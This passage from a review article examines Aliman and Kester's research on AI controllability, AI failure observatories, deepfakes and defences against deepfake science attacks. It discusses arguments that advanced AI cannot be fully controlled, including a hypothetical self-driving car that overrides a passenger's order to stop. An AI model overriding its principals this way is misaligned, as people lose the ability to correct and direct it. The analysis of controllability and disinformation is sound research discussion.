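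Three suggestions apply to machines. Developers could give AI data about human experience and include emotional and social factors in its goal functions. They could also equip it with social understanding. The most speculative suggestion is to give it a first-person experience of the world through several senses at once.

The paper reviews existing research and reports no new experiments. Some of the studies it cites measured performance on tests of divergent thinking or the quality of piano improvisation. Both differ greatly from inventing a defence against a new kind of attack. Aliman and Kester also ask whether making AI more creative would make it less controllable.

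### The AI safety paradox

Aliman and colleagues had an answer to that question. They call control and value alignment "conjugate requirements", a metaphor from physics, where the more exactly a particle's position is defined, the less exactly its momentum can be. Their reasoning amounts to this:

1. Every AI system is either Type I or Type II.
2. To share human values in every area of life, a system must understand human morality.
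3. Type I systems do not understand it well enough.
4. What a Type II system does will depend on knowledge it has yet to create, which nobody can predict.
5. People cannot control a system whose behaviour they cannot predict.
6. So no system can be both fully aligned with human values and under human control.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 5 is too strong. A chess player cannot predict a strong engine's moves, but the engine can only move pieces, and anyone can switch it off. A bank does not know what its employees will think of, but it can require two signatures on a large payment. Such limits might fail against a very capable system, but the cause would then be its capability, and the authors deliberately left intelligence out of their classification.

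Even if every premise is true, the argument describes only two extremes. In a trade-off, getting more of one thing means giving up some of the other. But when a society corrects a wrong weight in a car's goal function, the car fits that society's values better and is as controllable as before. A Type II system might also be neither controllable nor aligned, since the authors expect it to develop shared values with people only if it chooses to. To establish a trade-off, they would need to show that moral understanding and unpredictability increase together by degrees.

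Yampolskiy's own view is more pessimistic. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, whatever its type. In one of his examples, a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under "explicit" control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under "delegated" control, it does not wait for orders and takes the passenger wherever it judges best. Between these extremes, the passenger has less say the more the car uses its own judgement. This loss matters only when the passenger's order and the car's judgement differ, but the example supports a trade-off better than the paradox does, because it involves degrees and does not require a Type II machine. Yampolskiy's view also conflicts with the claim that Type I systems are comparatively easy to control, since a superintelligence could be Type I.

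The observatory paper describes a related disagreement about long-term strategy. "Artificial stupidity", which Yampolskiy had helped develop, would limit an AI's memory, speed and capacity for self-improvement, and build in human biases, to keep it near human level. Aliman's "eternal creativity" would enhance people and machines together and keep correcting errors indefinitely. Aliman and colleagues leave open which will work, if either does.

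### Are all current AIs still Type I?

Aliman's dissertation states that all current AIs are Type I. That was easy to accept in 2020, but AI systems have since proved major open theorems in mathematics. These proofs are important new knowledge, and at least some of it is probably explanatory, since a good proof can show why a theorem is true. Deutsch's discussion of chess programs suggests a possible reply. Chess programs search for a route to a goal they cannot change, and a theorem prover also works towards a fixed goal, a valid proof of a theorem that somebody usually chooses for it. In this it differs from a mathematician who decides which questions are worth asking. But a valid proof may need intermediate ideas that nobody specified, and finding those looks a lot like the conjecture and criticism that Deutsch reserves for people.

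The definition also requires that the system consciously understand what it creates. A correct proof is some evidence of understanding, though people disagree about how much, and hardly any evidence of consciousness. All AIs may therefore still be Type I, but the claim that they cannot make discoveries no longer supports that conclusion.

If developers wrongly treat a Type II system as Type I, they may, in Aliman and colleagues' view, be enslaving a person. If they make the opposite mistake, they give up control of a tool and may escape blame for what it does. Aliman and colleagues foresaw this second danger, warning that people who see harm and no obvious culprit tend to imagine an intentional agent. Their proposals contain no rule for a system whose type is in doubt.

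### An observatory for AI failures

By 2020, Italy, the Czech Republic, Germany and the OECD had set up AI observatories to inform policy. Aliman and colleagues proposed that such bodies study AI failures in two steps, as part of the socio-technological feedback-loop. The observatories would first record what went wrong, in a retrospective descriptive analysis, and then consider how it could plausibly have been worse, in a retrospective counterfactual risk analysis. Aliman and colleagues adapted the second step from Gordon Woo's work on hazards such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks.

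They demonstrated both steps on articles from 2018 to 2020 found by keyword search. They assigned each incident to one of the four main risks and grouped similar incidents into clusters. They then tried to imagine a version of each incident that would score at least 4 (lethal) on a harm scale from 1 (almost none) to 5 (existential). They dropped incidents for which they couldn't imagine one, along with any clusters this left empty. To get more variety, a separate group of researchers wrote worse versions for each remaining cluster without first seeing the earlier ideas.

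In one case, face recognition failed when people wore masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The developers had not anticipated masks, so the incident counts as Id. The authors grouped it with other failures under unforeseen conditions, involving language systems that gave unchanged responses to nonsensical questions and medical AI with hidden biases. For the descriptive step, they recommended phased deployment similar to vaccine approval, continued updating, and a human team ready to respond to anomalies.

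In the worse version, a more aggressive and unknown disease spreads while hospitals rely heavily on AI. The systems were trained on outdated data, or on new data so scarce that it is biased, and their unreliable advice puts lives at risk. The authors concluded that medicine, finance, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure should form response teams early, and that nobody should treat a system's measured performance as permanent. The counterfactual step made the earlier advice more specific, but that advice already included the main recommendation, a response team.

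The filtering depends heavily on the researchers' imagination. They kept eight of 15 clusters, five of which came from malicious design, with many of those five involving deepfakes. They dropped all five ordinary clusters of design mistakes, including one that contained inaccurate AI-aided diagnosis, although it is easy to imagine a wrong diagnosis killing a patient. They acknowledge that people judge harm differently, but did not test whether another team would keep the same clusters.

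Public databases have since come to provide much of the description. The AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor described in a paper weeks before the observatory proposal, collects reports of harm and near-harm from AI systems. The OECD's monitor gathers incidents from the news. The MIT AI Risk Repository catalogues risks and sorts them partly by intent and timing, much as Yampolskiy's taxonomy does. These projects come closest to the counterfactual step when they record near misses and what the OECD calls hazards, events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Those dangers actually arose, whereas Aliman and her co-authors wanted researchers to invent worse ones.

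Researchers could use a database of incidents to test whether inventing worse versions of them is worth the effort. Two teams could independently write worse versions of the same incidents, and researchers could later check whether the exercise had led anyone to prepare for failures they would otherwise have missed. The authors warn against reading their scenarios as predictions, but this test would not require the scenarios to come true.

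## Defending knowledge against deepfakes and AI-generated science

Many of the malicious incidents in the observatory study involved deepfakes, realistic recordings made or altered with AI. In late 2020 Aliman and Kester turned to this kind of deception, first in virtual reality (VR) and then in science. In *VR, Deepfakes and Epistemic Security* (2022), they described deepfakes as a threat to a society's epistemic security, meaning its ability to gain and check knowledge when people are trying to deceive it.

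### Fake worlds in virtual reality

They began with immersive journalism, VR news that puts the viewer inside the scene. In *Malicious Design in AIVR, Falsehood and Cybersecurity-oriented Immersive Defenses* (2020), they considered how someone could use deepfake techniques to spread disinformation through such news ("AIVR" is their abbreviation for AI combined with VR). They suggested that people from different fields develop defences together by working through fictional scenarios in VR.

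In the same month, *Facing Immersive “Post-Truth” in AIVR?* (Aliman and Kester, 2020) introduced the term "immersive falsehood" for fake virtual worlds built for malicious purposes. VR is good at forming lasting memories, so viewers might come to remember events that never happened. Immersive fakes could also be used to defame or extort people, corrupt historical and forensic records, or show convincing experiments that nobody carried out. Merely knowing that deepfakes exist can do harm by making people doubt genuine recordings, an effect Aliman and colleagues call "automated disconcertion". In Gabon, for example, such doubt contributed to the unrest around a failed military coup.

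Aliman and Kester don't think deepfakes and AI-generated science would create a "post-truth" age. In their view, people never had direct access to the truth, because the brain constructs perceptions just as it constructs moral judgements. They also distinguish social reality from physical reality. Fakes can disrupt people's agreement on whether to call Pluto a planet, but Pluto exists regardless, and people can still make testable guesses about it.

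A harder question is whether fakes could stop people from refuting false theories. They answer that no single experiment ever settles whether a theory is false, since the fault may lie in a background assumption, such as that the instruments worked. Immersive falsehood adds more bad assumptions and so slows refutation, which they call a difference of degree, not of kind. This argument is persuasive for theories that scientists can keep testing for decades. But courts and voters have to decide much sooner, and if checking takes enough time and effort, people will stop doing it.

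They proposed four defences but tested none of them:

- A headset could show viewers their own signs of arousal, such as a racing heart, to encourage a critical attitude.
- Training could mix real news scenes with plausible fakes.
- Viewers could experience the consequences of false memories and misplaced doubt in a simulation.
- Social media could reward criticism, perhaps with bots that draw attention to it.

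The arousal display could easily backfire, because a true report of a massacre should also make the heart race. Training has better evidence behind it, though the evidence comes from other settings. Longterm Wiki's *AI-Era Epistemic Security*, a reference page last updated in December 2025, reports that "inoculation" makes people 10–24% less susceptible to disinformation for at least three months. This usually means showing people weakened examples of manipulation so that they learn to resist it. Vivid fakes in VR are hardly weakened, and might plant the false memories they are supposed to prevent.

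### Attacks on science

In their 2021 workshop paper *Epistemic defenses against scientific and empirical adversarial AI attacks*, Aliman and Kester considered people who deliberately use AI-generated material to distort what scientists or engineers believe. They analysed two cases: fake data that misleads security engineers and AI-generated text that manipulates scientific writing. In their 2022 book chapter *Immoral programming*, they called these "deepfake science attacks" and added fake peer reviews as another example.

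An attacker could publish many contradictory papers to make a scientific dispute look impossible to resolve, or many papers that agree with each other to convince engineers that a weak security method is sound.

Aliman and Kester considered such attacks feasible but not yet common. They cited a 2021 experiment by Ranade and colleagues, in which cybersecurity experts labelled most of the AI-generated threat reports they saw as true, and a small study by Bartoli and Medvet, in which AI-written reviews misled experienced reviewers. Both studies used versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is primitive by today's standards. Aliman and Kester's own probing was informal. They gave GPT-2 the opening of their chapter twenty times and picked out telling fragments, including references to papers that don't exist.

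### Three defences

They mainly advise judging a scientific claim by how well it explains something compared with its rivals, and not by the data alone. They adopt Deutsch's standard that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing any of its details would spoil the whole explanation.

This is partly a reply to the philosopher Don Fallis, who argued that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. Bayes' rule, in terms of odds, shows what he means:

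odds after seeing the video = odds before × P(video | event) / P(video | no event)

Suppose the odds that a minister took a bribe are 1 to 10, and that a video of it is 100 times as likely to appear if it happened as if it didn't. The video raises the odds to 10 to 1. If easily made deepfakes reduce that factor to 2, the odds rise only to 1 to 5. Aliman and Kester respond that science progresses by comparing explanations and doesn't need to update such probabilities, so even a large number of fakes cannot make it meaningless. This response works better for theories than for single events, because a juror in the minister's trial would still lose most of the video's value as evidence, even if the juror refused to think in probabilities.

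They also recommend separating content from source, which they call "trust-disentanglement". They expect deepfake detection to remain a cat-and-mouse game, and point out that AI-generated text is not always false and may give a scientist a good idea. They advise scientists to practise "adversarial science" by attacking their own best theories and stating them boldly enough that a test could easily refute them.

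To put this into practice, they recommend registered reports, in which a journal judges a study's plan before anyone knows the results. They also propose a filter before peer review, in which human evaluators reject texts that explain nothing, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Students could practise by writing a text paragraph by paragraph while a language model writes rival continuations. An evaluator who sees only the first paragraph would then try to pick out the student's chain of reasoning.

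They add to these measures seven ways of using language models to make researchers more creative, adapted from their earlier list. For instance, a model could generate fictional papers as material for criticism. They also suggest using Augmented Utilitarianism to add moral or aesthetic criteria to the model's training objective. They present all of this as "design fiction" and warn that it could make science resilient but not immune, and that people should not fully automate it.

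The filter depends on Aliman and Kester's claim that Type I AI cannot imitate explanatory knowledge. This was more plausible for GPT-2, whose text became incoherent within a page, than it is for current models. An evaluator would probably struggle to tell their explanations from a student's. Aliman and Kester could reply that a good explanation deserves to pass even if a machine wrote it. That would be consistent with separating content from source, but the filter would then no longer keep attackers out.

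### A fabricated trial

Suppose a paper reports that zinc tablets halve infections after hip surgery, citing a trial of 2,000 patients that never took place. Its only explanation is that zinc "supports immunity", which could equally be said of magnesium or vitamin C. A reviewer impressed by the sample size might accept the paper, but one who followed Aliman and Kester would send it back because the explanation is too general.

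A better forger would add a proper explanation, claiming that surgery lowers blood zinc levels and that certain immune cells need zinc. The tablets should therefore help only patients who were short of zinc before surgery, and only in the first week. The forger would then invent data to match. Because this theory is specific, bold and hard to vary, the fake paper would rate as excellent by Aliman and Kester's standard.

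A registered report would not stop this forger, who could submit a good plan and then make up the data. It reduces the temptation for an ambitious scientist to improve disappointing results, because the journal has already agreed to publish them. Adversarial science has a better chance, because a bold prediction gives other hospitals a reason to test it. They will eventually find out if the theory is false, though patients may take useless tablets for years. But if the theory is true, the fraud may never be discovered, and doctors may rely on invented figures for the size of the benefit and the side effects.

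The advice can also lead reviewers to reject good work. Doctors used aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, so a reviewer who wanted a mechanism could have rejected an honest trial from that period.

The reviewer of the zinc paper most needs to know whether the 2,000 patients exist, which is a question about the source. Aliman and Kester acknowledged in 2020 that scientists often rely on one another's honesty in reporting results. Moldoveanu and Baum (2026), in *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, likewise describe public claims as resting on chains of testimony, inference, institutional certification and tacit trust. Ignoring the source makes sense for a mathematical proof, since readers can check every step themselves, but much less sense for data.

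### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Shafee (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, took up the first of the 2021 use cases, examining how attackers could use language models against systems that automatically process reports of cyber threats. Shafee concentrated on evasion, in which false text gets past the system, because it lets attackers flood the system with such text or corrupt its data. Aliman and Kester's defence is hard to apply here because it needs a person to judge each explanation, and these systems exist to process more reports than people can read.

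Their distrust of detection looks justified. Longterm Wiki reports that people spot deepfakes with 55.5% accuracy, barely better than guessing, and that automated detectors perform 45–50% worse on unfamiliar material. These are second-hand summary figures, but accuracy as low as 55.5% would be of little use to a newsroom. If 10 of the 1,000 videos it received were fake, and staff were 55.5% accurate on both real and fake videos, they would flag five or six of the fakes along with about 440 genuine videos.

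Judging explanations would not help the newsroom much either, because a short audio clip contains no theory to criticise. In April 2024 a fabricated recording of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., circulated with images of the South China Sea. *Voice-Cloning as Crisis Threat* (Zagrusvon, 2025), a master's dissertation, treats the incident as a case of limited AI detection, slow responses and a risk of escalation. Listeners can ask whether the president would plausibly say such a thing, but implausible things sometimes happen in a crisis, and officials may have only minutes to decide.

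In *Epilogue*, the closing chapter of a 2026 book on the obsession with innovation, Vaesen argues that AI makes fraud easier but does not change the nature of science's existing crisis. This view is close to Aliman and Kester's "difference of degree". Vaesen concludes that AI makes reforming the whole system more urgent, whereas Aliman and Kester put more of the burden on how individual researchers think.

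### Checking where a file came from

The main rival approach is provenance, a record of where a file came from and who has changed it. C2PA, a technical standard that major platforms have adopted, attaches a digitally signed record of this kind to an image or video. In *Restoring Trust in the Age of Deepfakes*, Pfeiffer and Krishna propose a system based on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter unnoticed.

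For the zinc trial, a journal could require patient records that the hospital's computers had signed and dated as staff entered them. The two approaches would then catch different frauds:

| Case | Judging the explanation | Checking provenance |
|---|---|---|
| A real hospital publishes a result with no real explanation | Flags it | Misses it |
| A forger with no patients invents data for a good theory | Misses it until someone repeats the trial | Catches it |
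| A hospital employee enters imaginary patients to support a good theory | Misses it until someone repeats the trial | Misses it |
| Someone alters a genuine, signed video | Often misses it | Catches it |

To catch the dishonest employee early, an inspector would have to visit the hospital and look for the patients, which requires the institutional trust that Aliman and Kester hoped science could do without. Provenance also has a drawback, because honest people without approved equipment may find that nobody believes them. Separating content from source at least allows their claims to be considered.

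### The explanatory blockchain and later preprints

Aliman and Kester wrote in 2022 that a well-explained message could protect its own integrity, as if an "invisible blockchain" connected its parts. In later manuscripts this became the "explanatory blockchain". In an ordinary blockchain, each entry contains a code calculated from the one before, so a computer can detect tampering. In an explanatory blockchain, roughly speaking, the entries are ideas that depend on one another, and a forger who replaces one should leave a gap that a careful reader can notice. This check depends on the reader's judgement instead of a calculated code, and it fails when a lie is consistent, because there is no gap to notice.

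In their 2024 preprint *Science in the Age of Algorithmic Chrysopoeia?*, Aliman and Kester use the term for humanity's best current theories. They liken claims that superintelligent AI is near to chrysopoeia, the alchemists' art of making gold, and would accept such a claim only on three conditions. The system must outdo the whole of civilisation, not just one person. Its makers must explain how they built it and why intelligence, creativity and consciousness are algorithmic. The system must also make several creative leaps that each overturn a scientific paradigm, such as explaining how to create a new universe in a laboratory.

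They hold that algorithms cannot make such leaps. AI's recent proofs of major theorems would probably not change their minds, since a proof can add to existing mathematics without overturning it. They also reject the term "agents" for AI systems, although such systems are now widely used, whatever they are called. The conditions are so demanding that a system could fall far short of them and still be dangerous in the wrong hands, so failing them is little evidence of safety. They are more convincing when they warn that people who overestimate AI may let it make safety-critical decisions that it does not understand.

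Two other manuscripts from 2024 are more playful and harder to assess. In *The Deepfake Universe Apocalypse?*, Aliman and Kester use the metaphor of a "GPT-Universe" and ask whether 2024 might be remembered for the first "universe-sized algorithmic hype bubble". *Bending Deepfake Geometry?* concludes an "epistemic art project" and collects strategies from science, philosophy and art for resisting deception.

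All three are unpublished preprints and have attracted little attention. In April 2025, the philosophy index PhilPapers showed 126 downloads and no citations for *Bending Deepfake Geometry?*. The 2025 chapter with Wernaart, also listed by Utrecht University, is about the moral programming of extended reality, including VR.
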